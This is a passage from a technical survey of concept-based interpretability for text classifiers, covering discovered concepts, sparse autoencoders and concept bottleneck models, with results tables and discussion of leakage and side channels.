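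On AG News, with ten concepts, a new classifier trained afterwards on the excerpts identified the right concept 78% of the time with the extra loss and 31% without it. The extra loss lowered topic-label accuracy by only 0.7 points. A simpler remedy, penalising the number of concepts present, reached 56% and lowered topic-label accuracy by more.

The researchers read the excerpts themselves and found most of the AG News concepts they examined easy to describe, though they called one "less clearly defined". No one tested whether other people recognise these concepts. The beer reviews provide firmer evidence. In the best run, 97% of the words picked for one concept came from passages annotators had marked as about appearance, and 92% of those for another came from passages about smell. Five of the ten concepts passed 50% for some aspect, but none did for taste.

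*EDUCE* does not rule out encoding, because the network that picks the excerpts processes the full text. The network could pick "The staff were kind" only when the rest of the review is favourable, and a neutral phrase otherwise. The excerpts that switch on concept 1 would still be consistent, so the extra classifier would not detect the problem.

### Adding up the aspects

Antognini and Faltings' model, ConRAT, picks one passage of fixed length for each concept and decides whether the concept is present. It then passes on the words themselves, while *EDUCE* passes on only a yes or no. A recurrent network turns each passage into a score for every class, and the model adds the scores up:

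score for class y = Σₖ αₖ sₖ Pₖ(y)

Here Pₖ(y) is the score from passage k, sₖ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and αₖ is a learned weight that is the same for every text. Because the score comes from the passage, a single concept can cover all remarks about staff and count for or against the hotel, depending on whether the passage contains "kind" or "rude".

Two regularisers, extra terms in the loss, keep the concepts distinct. One penalises passages that share words. If two ten-word passages share four words, it adds 4² + 4² = 32 to the sum, because it counts the pair in both orders. The other penalises similarity between the passages' vectors, which discourages two concepts from covering the same subject in different places in the text.

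With five concepts and ten-word passages, removing the first regulariser raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.1% but lowered the average token F1 from 26.9 to 18.4. Removing the second gave an accuracy of 90.9% and a token F1 of 17.0. A developer tuning the model for accuracy alone would therefore have removed both regularisers.

ConRAT learned only from the overall ratings of 50,000 beer reviews and the predictions of a classifier trained on the full text. Antognini and Faltings kept the five of its ten concepts that overlapped least and matched them by hand to the five aspects people had marked. With 20-word passages, ConRAT's average token F1 was 44.9, compared with 34.8 for INVRAT and 24.9 for the 2016 design, although both of these had trained on the ratings for each aspect separately. Matching the concepts by hand probably helped ConRAT somewhat. Five 20-word passages can also cover 100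 of the 184 words in an average review, which is a lot of text for an explanation. With ten-word passages, ConRAT's lead over INVRAT shrank to 2.5 points (28.0 against 25.5).

Crowd workers each saw only the words selected for one concept and had to guess both the aspect and the sentiment. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Of the five methods tested, participants had the highest success rate with ConRAT's passages, so people could recognise many of its concepts from a single example.

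A concept's score in the sum is not always a reliable measure of the reviewer's opinion of that aspect, though readers may take it as one. Without training on appearance ratings, ConRAT predicted the sentiment about appearance correctly in 92.3% of reviews with ten-word passages but only 67.7% with 20-word passages, even though the longer passages agreed better with the human annotations.

Extracting concepts also does not replace a deliberate search for evidence against the label. On Amazon reviews with sections headed "pros" and "cons", ConRAT was better than Chang and colleagues' method at finding evidence for the label (a token F1 of 36.6 against 24.2) but worse at finding evidence against it (23.6 against 32.2).

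### Phrases from a parse tree

*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) uses a parser to divide each sentence into nested phrases, such as "The staff" and "fixed our booking in minutes", which serve as its units of explanation. The model averages the token vectors in a phrase, subtracts the vector for the whole text and classifies the difference, which is meant to represent the text without the phrase. If the predicted label has a probability of 0.9 given the whole text and 0.3 given the difference, the phrase gets a relevance of 0.6. Another layer retrieves the five or ten phrases from the training data whose vectors are most similar to the vector for the text.

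SelfExplain uses additional losses to train both layers to predict the label, but its final prediction still comes from the whole text, so the highlighted phrases may not have determined that prediction. A phrase from one sentence is also closer to a rationale than to a concept that recurs across texts.

Fourteen computer science students compared explanations of predictions on 50 film review sentences. They judged that SelfExplain's explanations justified the predictions better than those of two common post-hoc methods, by a margin of 32%, and were easier to understand, by a margin of 29%. These ratings measure plausibility. In a smaller test, three judges tried to predict the model's output on 16 sentences, and seeing the explanations improved their success by 22% on average.

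A classifier trained only on the retrieved phrases, as in the last step of FRESH, was 93% accurate, while one trained on the full sentences was 90% accurate. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that the phrases help resolve ambiguities in the text, but the phrases may just reveal the classifier's prediction, because the search for them starts from a vector trained to predict the label. For example, for a complaint that a film felt as long as a dog-sled race, the model retrieved "exploitation piece" and "heart attack", which match the sentence's negative tone but not its content.

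### Feedback from a language model

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ECO-Concept, which uses a language model to make concepts easier to understand. The model represents each of 20 concepts by a learned vector. For every token, it divides a limited amount of attention among the concepts. It then adds up each concept's attention over the text, and a linear classifier receives only the 20 totals. If concept 4 receives 0.8 from "kind", 0.5 from "fixed" and nothing from the other words, its total is 1.3. As in ConRAT, extra losses keep each concept consistent across texts and different from the others.

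After this first stage, GPT-4o receives the ten strongest examples of each concept and either summarises the concept in at most ten words or reports that it found no relation. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, uses the summary to mark matching words in other texts. Training penalises the squared difference between these marks and the concept's attention. If the marks for "staff were kind" are 1, 0 and 1 and the attention values are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. A concept without a clear meaning gets only zeros, so training weakens it. The penalty is larger for concepts that influence the label more. The cycle repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

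Depending on the dataset, 60% to 85% of ECO-Concept's 20 final concepts had a clear meaning. The predicted label can still depend on the other three to eight. ECO-Concept used the same summary prompt to guide training and to judge which concepts were clear, so this measure favours it.

The tests with people are more independent. In one, participants saw four highlighted texts and had to pick the one that did not share a concept with the other three. Depending on the dataset, they were right 70% to 90% of the time with ECO-Concept and 63% to 85% with COCKATIEL, a method for classifiers that are already trained. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

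In another test, participants predicted the model's output. Their success rate rose from 80.8% without an explanation to 98.3% with one on beer reviews, and from 70.8% to 86.7% on AG News. With COCKATIEL's explanations, it was 96.7% and 83.3%. Each dataset had 20 texts with three answers per text, so the difference from COCKATIEL on beer reviews is a single answer. The explanations also showed how much each concept contributed to the classes, so participants could to some extent read off the answer.

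The next table gives the accuracy of the four models in percent. The ordinary classifier is a recurrent network for the first two models and RoBERTa for the other two.

| Model | Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDUCE | DBpedia, 14 topics | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| EDUCE | AG News | 92.1 | 87.5 |
| ConRAT | Beer, overall rating | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| SelfExplain | Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two classes | 94.8 | 95.1 |
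| SelfExplain | Stanford Sentiment Treebank, five classes | 53.5 | 54.3 |
| ECO-Concept | AG News | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| ECO-Concept | Restaurant reviews, five classes | 68.2 | 69.7 |

Using concepts no longer seems to reduce accuracy, but the later models also pass more information to the final step. In EDUCE, that step receives ten yes-or-no values. In ConRAT it receives up to 100 words, in SelfExplain the whole text, and in ECO-Concept 20 decimal numbers from an encoder that has already mixed information from all the words. High accuracy in the later models is therefore weaker evidence that the concepts contain all the information needed to predict the label.

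### Factorising a classifier's activations

These four models all replace the classifier. To explain one that is already in use, researchers look for concepts in its activations. COCKATIEL (2023) collects the activations of the last layer in a matrix A, with one row per piece of text and one column per dimension. It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ U W, with no negative numbers in U or W

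Each row of W describes one concept as a pattern of activations, and each row of U gives the strength of every concept in one piece of text. The developer chooses the number of concepts, which equals the number of rows in W.

Suppose concept 1 has the pattern (2, 0, 1) and concept 2 has (0, 3, 1). A text with strengths 1.5 and 0.5 has the activations 1.5 × (2, 0, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 3, 1) = (3, 1.5, 2). Because the patterns and strengths are never negative, concepts can only add to the activations, which makes it easier to treat them as parts of the text's content.

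Sun and colleagues, who developed a competing method, applied COCKATIEL to RoBERTa classifiers and found that 35% to 65% of its 20 concepts had a clear meaning. They used their own summary prompt.

### Sparse autoencoders

The factorisation works with a small number of concepts, but a network may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder allows for this. It is a small network that turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

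z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt vector ĥ, and researchers treat these features as candidate concepts. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the use of features. Suppose a perfect reconstruction needs three features with strengths 2, 1 and 0.2, and their directions are perpendicular and have length 1. With λ = 0.5, the weakest feature adds 0.10 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.2² = 0.04 to the error, so training removes it. The penalty also lowers the strengths of the remaining features. The strongest settles at 1.75 instead of 2, because below 1.75 the error would rise faster than the penalty falls. A common alternative avoids this shrinkage by keeping only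 the k strongest features for each input, with no penalty on their strengths.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, adapt the autoencoder to classifiers. Their version, ClassifSAE, uses only the activations of the token from which the language model predicts the label. A small classifier is trained together with the autoencoder to reproduce the language model's predictions from a subset of the features, which concentrates the relevant features in that subset. A penalty also applies to features that are active in more than 10% of the texts in a batch. For example, if a feature is active in 30 of 100 texts, the penalty is the sum of its 20 weakest activations.

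The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with 20 concepts, averaged over four datasets. ConceptSHAP (2020) looks for concepts that are enough to reproduce the predictions, while HI-Concept (2024) looks for concepts that change the predictions when removed. The second column of scores shows how often removing a concept changes the label of a text in which it is active. The third shows how similar those texts are to one another, as measured by a separate sentence encoder.

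| Method | Predictions preserved | Label changed by removal | Similarity | Share of texts per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 89.2% | 2.4% | 0.39 | 25.1% |
| HI-Concept | 98.3% | 7.3% | 0.10 | 61.3% |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 88.9% | 16.0% | 0.07 | 41.9% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.4% | 17.6% | 0.37 | 10.1% |

ClassifSAE has the best combination of scores here, but the ranking depends on the classifier. With BERT, removing a concept changed the label 29.7% of the time for HI-Concept and 9.9% for ClassifSAE, but ClassifSAE had higher similarity (0.45 against 0.18). On AG News with the Llama model, ClassifSAE trained in 14 minutes and HI-Concept in 84, because ClassifSAE does not run any part of the language model during training.

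The similarity score replaces human judgement, but a feature that merely repeats the label "sports" would score well, because articles on the same topic resemble each other anyway. Le Bail and colleagues give examples of finer concepts, such as one for cybersecurity and spam, but did not test whether people recognise them.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a new classifier from sparse autoencoder features. They started with a version of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, that had been fine-tuned to detect AI-written text. On familiar kinds of text, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 98.0, and a linear classifier using its well-described features had 96.8. On an unfamiliar test set, the two classifiers scored 75.2 and 75.4, so the new one had the same weakness as the original. A classifier using features from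 Gemma before fine-tuning scored 92.2 on that test set, after the researchers had adapted the autoencoders to this kind of text.

Many of the discovered features are extremely specific. In a collection of peer reviews, one feature responded to double colons after bold section headings. It was active in 54,293 reviews written by GPT-4o and in 11 written by people. Hardly anyone would have listed this as a concept in advance, and an auditor can now decide whether a detector should be allowed to use it.

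### Finding the features worth reading

An autoencoder can produce thousands of features, too many to inspect. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool that ranks these features by their connection with a classifier's predictions and mistakes. In the paper's example, a BERT classifier for AG News has 768 activations per token, and the autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight of which are active at each token.

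For each feature, the tool takes the articles in which that feature is active and counts each combination of true and predicted label. If a feature is active in 50 articles, and 12 of them are science articles that the classifier labelled "business", its score for that mistake is 24%. Sorting by this score ranks features by how often the mistake occurs when they are active. It does not show that a feature causes the mistake, since the tool does not remove the feature and run the classifier again.

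Five doctoral students who work on interpretability each explored the classifier for half an hour. They found the rankings helpful but wanted to see whole articles instead of short extracts. Without the full text, they couldn't tell whether some apparent mistakes were really labeling errors in the dataset. Some features had no clear meaning, and others did not respond as expected when the students typed in test sentences. The study tested usability and did not measure whether the tool helped anyone find a real fault.

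### Concepts at several layers

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) combines parts of both approaches. Small modules attached to several layers of a transformer turn each token's vector into a list of concept values, and a learned gate between 0 and 1 reduces the values that do not matter for that token. The model then takes a weighted average of each concept's values over the text and predicts the label from these averages alone. The modules do not change the vectors that pass between the transformer's layers.

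A concept's contribution to a label is the product of its layer's weight for that label, the concept's value and the concept's classifier weight. If these are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5, the contribution is 0.6. When the value and the classifier weight are both negative, the contribution is still positive, so the opposite of a concept can also support a label.

One version trains the transformer and the concepts together. The other uses a transformer already fine-tuned for the task and keeps it fixed, which suits a developer who wants to make an existing encoder easier to inspect. The second version still replaces the old classifier's final step, so the explanation applies to the new predictions.

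| Dataset and measure | Ordinary classifier | Learned together | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, 28 labels, macro F1 | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.509 |
| AG News, accuracy | 0.948 | 0.944 | 0.951 |
| Toxic comments, F1 for the main label | 0.716 | 0.708 | – |

The loss on emotions came mainly from rare labels. Starting from a fine-tuned encoder recovered most of it.

To check that the concepts matter, Ranjbar and colleagues set the ten concept values that most supported an emotion label to zero. This lowered the label's probability by 0.283 in the jointly trained version, while zeroing ten random values lowered it by 0.001. But the probability fell even more, by 0.371, in a control model with the same structure and no losses to shape the concepts. The test therefore shows that the final step uses these values, which the design makes likely anyway, but not that they are meaningful concepts.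 On AG News, the concept losses did make a difference. Zeroing the top values lowered the probability by 0.395 more than zeroing random ones, compared with 0.049 more in the control.

The concept values can also be used to adjust a classifier after training. On toxic comments, the researchers learned new gates for the concepts and a small correction for each label, leaving everything else fixed. Replacing one identity term with another then changed the toxicity score by 0.24 on average, down from 0.45. However, F1 for the main label fell from 0.708 to 0.698, and the model became worse at recognising toxic comments that mention an identity group.

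### The name is a hypothesis

A discovered concept needs a name before users can understand the explanation. Usually a person or a language model reads the texts in which the concept is strongest and describes what they have in common. The name does not affect the prediction, so training does not correct a wrong name.

Suppose a concept is present in 60 of 1,000 hotel reviews, and all 60 thank the staff for solving a problem. Someone who reads the ten strongest examples might name the concept "praises the staff", which fits all 60 reviews. But if 200 of the 1,000 reviews praise the staff, the name also fits 140 reviews where the concept is absent. A user who sees "praises the staff: no" under a warm thank-you to the receptionist will think the classifier missed the remark, when the actual error is that the concept's name is too broad.

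More examples of the concept cannot reveal this mistake, because they all fit the name. In ECO-Concept's evaluation, participants rated their agreement with GPT-4o's summaries at 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5, but they saw only three of the strongest examples for each concept, so their ratings could not reveal the mistake either.

Dugan and colleagues use a stricter test. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describes a feature in at most 20 words after seeing texts in which it is strong, weak or inactive. The same model then receives only the description and 50 texts, and predicts how strongly the feature responds to each. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual strength, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions score below 0.7.

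Even a perfect score can be misleading. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the description "the word Tom" scores perfectly but is wrong for any text where "Tom" appears without "Hello". In an informal check of some of their features, about half had an essentially perfect description, and the rest had descriptions that were too broad to varying degrees.

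A developer should therefore also test each name on texts that fit it but might not activate the concept, and write such texts if the data contain none. For "praises the staff", one such text might thank a friendly receptionist when nothing had gone wrong. If the text does not activate the concept, the name needs to be narrower.

Discarding every concept without a reliable name can substantially reduce a classifier's performance. In Dugan and colleagues' experiments, the threshold of 0.7 lowered F1 only from 97.5 to 96.8 for the fine-tuned detector on familiar text. But it lowered F1 from 88.9 to 80.9 on unfamiliar text for a classifier built on Gemma's original features, where neither the model nor the autoencoders were fine-tuned.

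## Predicting through named concepts

To build a concept bottleneck, a developer names the concepts first, rather than discovering them and naming them afterwards. The developer then scores every text on each concept and fits a simple predictor, usually a linear one, to the scores.

Suppose the classifier again predicts whether the hotel guest will come back, and the list contains staff, cleanliness, food and quiet. Each concept gets +1 for praise, −1 for a complaint, and 0 if the review is mixed or doesn't mention it. With invented weights, the hotel review might give this result:

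| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution | Corrected score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1.2 | +1 | 1.2 | +1 | 1.2 |
| Cleanliness | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.9 |
| Food | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Quiet | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Total | | | −0.3 | | 0.6 |

The scoring model has wrongly scored "small but spotless" as a mixed remark about cleanliness. The total of −0.3 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.3) = 0.43 that the guest returns, so the label is "does not return". A user who notices the mistake changes the cleanliness score to +1. This raises the total to 0.6 and the probability to 0.65, so the label changes to "returns". This kind of correction is called an intervention and needs no retraining.

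The weights are easy to read because they are the same for every text, but this also means the predictor can't adjust them to context. *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who reports a drug's side effects but adds that most other medications cause them too. A linear bottleneck still gives the side effects their full weight.

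### Who writes the list and scores the texts

People can choose the concepts and label the texts, as in CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews in which annotators marked food, service, ambiance and noise. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) allows each concept to be positive, negative or unknown, and adds concepts from ChatGPT to the human ones. *CLMN* (Yang, 2025) describes this kind of extension, in which ChatGPT suggested concepts such as cleanliness and menu variety, then labelled more reviews after seeing a few labelled examples.

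Human labels may not be necessary for simple concepts. De Santis and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, whether each concept was present in a text. On CEBaB and a collection of drug reviews, its answers matched the human labels more closely than did the predictions of concept layers trained on all the available annotations.

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, use GPT-4 both to choose the concepts and to score texts on them. Their Text Bottleneck Models start with an empty list of concepts. In each of 30 rounds, GPT-4 receives training texts that the current concepts do not distinguish and proposes a new concept. For example, a three-star review that complains about a limited menu and a five-star review that praises a varied one may both get +1 for food and atmosphere. Adding "menu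 variety" separates them. A new concept stays on the list only if it improves predictions on a random sample of 100 training texts by a set margin.

Each concept comes with a question, a set of possible answers and criteria for choosing among them. For a product's build quality, "positive" counts as +1 and "negative" as −1, while "uncertain" and "not applicable" both count as 0, so the predictor can't distinguish mixed remarks from no remarks. GPT-4 also quotes a supporting passage for each answer. The quote makes the answer easier to check, but like any requested highlight, it may not show what determined the answer.

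On 12 datasets, these models were competitive with GPT-4 prompted with a few examples and with a fine-tuned DeBERTa (a BERT-type model), but less accurate than a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. They did better on sentiment than on news and science. In a manual check, GPT-4 scored most sentiment concepts accurately but had more difficulty with concepts for detecting fake news.

DBpedia, a topic dataset, has 560,000 training texts, so asking a language model about each of 476 concepts in every text would take about 267 million requests. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a method called CB-LLM. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, with one request per class. A sentence encoder then turns each text and each concept into a vector, and the product of the two vectors is the concept score. A layer on top of a language model learns to reproduce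 these scores, and a linear predictor with few non-zero weights assigns the label. Scoring the largest datasets took about 1.6 hours, while an 8-billion-parameter language model needed 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts.

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) introduces CT-CBM, which builds its list of concepts from the texts themselves. Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small language model, names the topics of each text in a single request. The method then groups similar topics into candidate concepts, so "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both fall under "supernatural entities". It ranks the candidates by how strongly each one affects an existing classifier's predictions, multiplied by how easily a linear rule can detect it in that classifier's vectors.

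### When the list is incomplete

If the concept list leaves out something that affects the label, accuracy falls. Six yes-or-no concepts allow only 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so they can't distinguish all 77 kinds of customer request in Banking-77, however well the model scores them. De Santis and colleagues' results show how large the loss can be. Both concept models in the table use the same concept answers from Mixtral, but the linear bottleneck has fixed weights, while LICEM, their own model, calculates new weights for each text.

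| Dataset | Unrestricted classifier | Linear bottleneck | LICEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, film reviews | 86.9% | 85.0% | 88.4% |
| CEBaB, restaurant reviews | 88.8% | 82.7% | 89.6% |
| TREC-50, types of question | 86.3% | 45.7% | 80.0% |
| CLINC-OOS, 151 kinds of request | 85.1% | 12.4% | 76.9% |
| Banking-77 | 91.8% | 7.9% | 89.3% |

A few concepts are nearly enough for film reviews, but not for many narrow classes. The choice of predictor can also limit the result. When De Santis and colleagues trained the concept layer on CEBaB's human labels, the linear bottleneck reached 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points between runs. Boosted decision trees on the same kind of concept layer reached 83.0%. A developer who gets a poor result should therefore try another predictor before adding concepts.

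CT-CBM adds concepts until the list seems complete. It starts with a set that covers at least 99% of the training texts. After each addition, it trains two models: one predicts from the concepts alone, and the other also has a residual connection, a direct path from the text's vector to the label. If the second model is much more accurate, the concepts still lack information that helps predict the label. The method stops once the first model reaches at least 95% of the second model's performance, then discards the residual connection.

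The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three methods that use BERT. C3M is the 2023 method that combines human and ChatGPT concepts, although in this comparison the labels came from Gemma.

| Dataset | BERT | C3M | CB-LLM | CT-CBM | Concepts, C3M and CB-LLM | Concepts, CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 41 | 12 |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 63 | 18 |
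| Ledgar, contract clauses | 95.6 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 78 | 13 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 57 | 15 |
| Film genres | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 68 | 14 |

CT-CBM is about as accurate as the other two with far fewer concepts, which makes its explanations much easier to read. All three methods do worse on the medical abstracts, where they lose about five or six points. CT-CBM's rule still accepted its concept list as complete there, probably because the rule compares the two bottleneck models with each other and not with the original classifier.

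Bhan and colleagues also measured how accurately each method detects its concepts, using F1 in percent:

| Dataset | C3M | CB-LLM | CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 68.8 | 56.0 | 74.5 |
| DBpedia | 79.5 | 56.0 | 92.9 |
| Ledgar | 64.7 | 47.7 | 80.2 |
| Medical abstracts | 53.5 | 29.2 | 62.3 |
| Film genres | 68.7 | 29.8 | 84.5 |

This comparison favours CT-CBM, which deliberately picks concepts that are easy to detect, while the other methods have to detect the whole list. CB-LLM is at a further disadvantage because its continuous scores had to be converted to yes or no. The correct answers also came from a language model, Gemma, so the figures measure agreement with Gemma rather than with people. When CT-CBM used its own topic labels, which take fewer resources to produce, its F1 fell to 52.1 on AG News and 50.4 on film genres, although its accuracy hardly changed.

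A longer list with more detailed answers can preserve most of the information even in a difficult task. *ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) used a language model to write 50 questions about hospital admission notes and answer them for every patient. A second language model predicted from the answers whether the patient would die in intensive care. AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The best AUC from the answers was 0.860 or 0.869, depending on which model answered the questions, compared with 0.889 and 0.882 from the full notes. Doctors can inspect the questions and remove one about a protected attribute such as gender. But the answers are free text and the final predictor is a fine-tuned language model, so nobody can see directly how much each answer contributed.

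### When the scores carry more than their names

A bottleneck can also be accurate because of concept leakage, which resembles encoding in rationales. Continuous scores make leakage easy. Suppose the concept is "mentions breakfast", with scores from 0 to 1, and the model learns the concepts and the label together. The model might give 0.80 to reviews by guests who return and 0.95 to reviews by guests who don't. A reader would interpret both scores as "yes". But with a weight of −40 and a constant of 35, the predictor's totals are 3 and −3, which give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 that the guest returns.

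Encoding information this way reduces concept accuracy only slightly. Lowering the probability of a correct "yes" from 0.95 to 0.80 raises the concept's cross-entropy by only 0.17. CB-LLM and CT-CBM penalise large weights, which makes the encoded information harder to use, but the model can still spread it over several concepts.

Leakage can also come from the list of concepts itself. In Ludan and colleagues' example for restaurant reviews, one of the two most important concepts is whether the customer recommends the restaurant, which is so close to the star rating that it explains little about the rating. They also checked the generated concepts manually and found that some amounted to the classification task.

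CB-LLM may introduce leakage directly during training, because it uses the correct label to change the concept scores before the concept layer learns them. If a concept came from ChatGPT's list for a class other than the text's label, its score becomes zero. Suppose "cold food" is on the list for negative reviews and scores 0.38 for the hotel review. If that review is labeled positive, the training target becomes zero even though the breakfast was cold. In a negative review with the same sentence, the target stays at 0.38. The layer therefore learns to detect cold food in negative reviews, although the concept's name covers cold food in any review.

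The table shows the effect on accuracy, in percent. The second column of scores is for a baseline in the style of Text Bottleneck Models and C3M, with concept labels from Llama 3 8B for 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | RoBERTa | Llama-labelled concepts | CB-LLM without the step | CB-LLM with the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 92.7 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp, business reviews | 97.8 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
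| AG News | 95.1 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| DBpedia | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to correcting wrong scores. This is plausible for news, where a sports article's high score on a business concept may well be wrong. It is less plausible for reviews, which often mix praise and complaints. Leakage would produce the same gain, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

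In one of their own experiments, they removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, and its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model found a clear complaint about prices in 2,162 of these reviews (79%). The "overpriced" score evidently also mattered in many of the other 564, perhaps because it carried more general information about dissatisfaction, although the checking model may have missed some complaints.

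### Side channels

A side channel is a path from the text to the label that bypasses the concept scores. Yang's CLMN has one, because its final prediction uses the original text features together with vectors for the concepts. A separate part of the model produces logical rules such as "good food and not noisy", but Yang expects that predicting from these rules alone would work poorly. The rules may therefore have little to do with how the model reaches its final prediction.

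LICEM's side channel is harder to notice because its last step is a linear equation over the concept scores. It calculates the equation's weights from detailed vectors for each text, so the weights can carry label information too. On Banking-77, LICEM reached 89.3% with the same concept answers that gave the linear bottleneck 7.9% and a decision tree 8.3%, so nearly all of its accuracy must come from information outside those answers. De Santis and colleagues argue that LICEM should suffer less from leakage because changing a concept score has a large effect on its predictions. This shows that the predictions depend on the scores, but the weights can still supply the remaining label information.

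Side channels also weaken interventions. Sun and colleagues show this with a version of CB-LLM that generates text, which requires extra, unnamed neurons. They switched on the neuron for a topic or sentiment and measured how often the generated text matched it, which was 21% of the time for DBpedia topics and 52% for AG News topics. They then trained a small linear classifier to detect the concepts in the unnamed neurons, and trained those neurons to make its output uninformative. This raised the success rates to 76% and 85%. The same training could help a text classifier with a side channel, although a linear classifier can't detect every kind of hidden information.

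### Testing for leakage

The simplest test is to round every score to yes or no and fit a new predictor to the results. If accuracy falls sharply, the old predictor was probably using information that rounding removed. Some of the loss can be legitimate, because a score may also express how strongly a concept is present.

If human concept labels are available, a developer can also train a flexible model to predict the class label from them and compare its accuracy with that of the bottleneck. Predicted concept scores contain errors, so if they predict the class label better than the correct values do, they almost certainly carry extra information. This comparison can reveal the problem with "cold food", which rounding cannot, since a yes-or-no score can also depend on the class label.

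A third test replaces the chosen concepts with random ones. Bhan and colleagues ran a version of CT-CBM that ranked concepts at random but was otherwise unchanged. Its accuracy was 90.5% on AG News (90.6% with the normal ranking), 99.5% on DBpedia (also 99.5%) and 91.7% on film genres (92.7%). Perhaps almost any dozen concepts that cover the texts are informative enough to classify them, but leakage would give the same result. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the chosen concepts are the right ones.

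CT-CBM is meant to reduce leakage through its residual connection. During training, this connection can carry information the concepts miss, so the concept scores are less likely to encode it. Bhan and colleagues do not measure whether this works. Correcting up to four concept scores per text raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.8% on AG News and from 92.7% to 94.0% on film genres. The predictor must therefore use the scores at least partly as their names suggest, though it may also use them in other ways.

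*Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* does not train a separate concept model and predicts only from the similarity between a text and each concept. This removes one place where label information can enter the scores. But similarities are continuous too, and a text can resemble the phrase "cold food" only because its tone is negative.

### Selecting passages before scoring concepts

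A concept score does not show which words produced it. *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a rationale with a bottleneck. Its model, CLARITY, selects a continuous passage of about 20% of the text, turns it into a list of concept values between 0 and 1, and predicts the label from these values. For the hotel review, it might select the sentence about the staff, give a helpfulness concept a high value and predict "returns". A user could then check the passage and the concept separately.

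The next table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows how often the DistilBERT version predicted the same label when given only the selected passage.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | CLARITY, DistilBERT | CLARITY, BERT | Same label from the passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 92% |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 94% |
| CEBaB | 78.9 | 78.4 | 79.1 | 83% |
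| Yelp | 96.2 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 88% |
| SST-2 | 90.7 | 90.1 | – | 85% |

The combination loses almost no accuracy, but its predictions can depend on words it didn't select. On CEBaB, removing those words changed the label in 17% of cases (last column). CLARITY selects words only after encoding the full text, so information from the other words can still affect the prediction. It also has an optional side channel that passes a vector for the whole text to the final classifier.

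A bigger problem is that CLARITY's concepts seem to act as a single signal for general sentiment, so a user can't correct the model's assessment of the food without affecting everything else. CLARITY learns the concepts without concept labels, so they have numbers instead of names. In the examples that Bailleux and colleagues analysed, the ten most active concepts always switched on together. One of them, number 12, had a value of 0.87 or 0.88 whether the review was about food, service, ambiance or noise. The researchers also changed individual concepts in five texts, which made almost no difference to the prediction in four of them. In the fifth, changing any of the concepts reversed it.

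To keep the concepts different, CLARITY's training includes a term that pushes their weight vectors to be perpendicular. But two concepts with perpendicular weights can still be active in all the same texts, so comparing when concepts are active, as these researchers did, is a useful check for any model that learns its own concepts.

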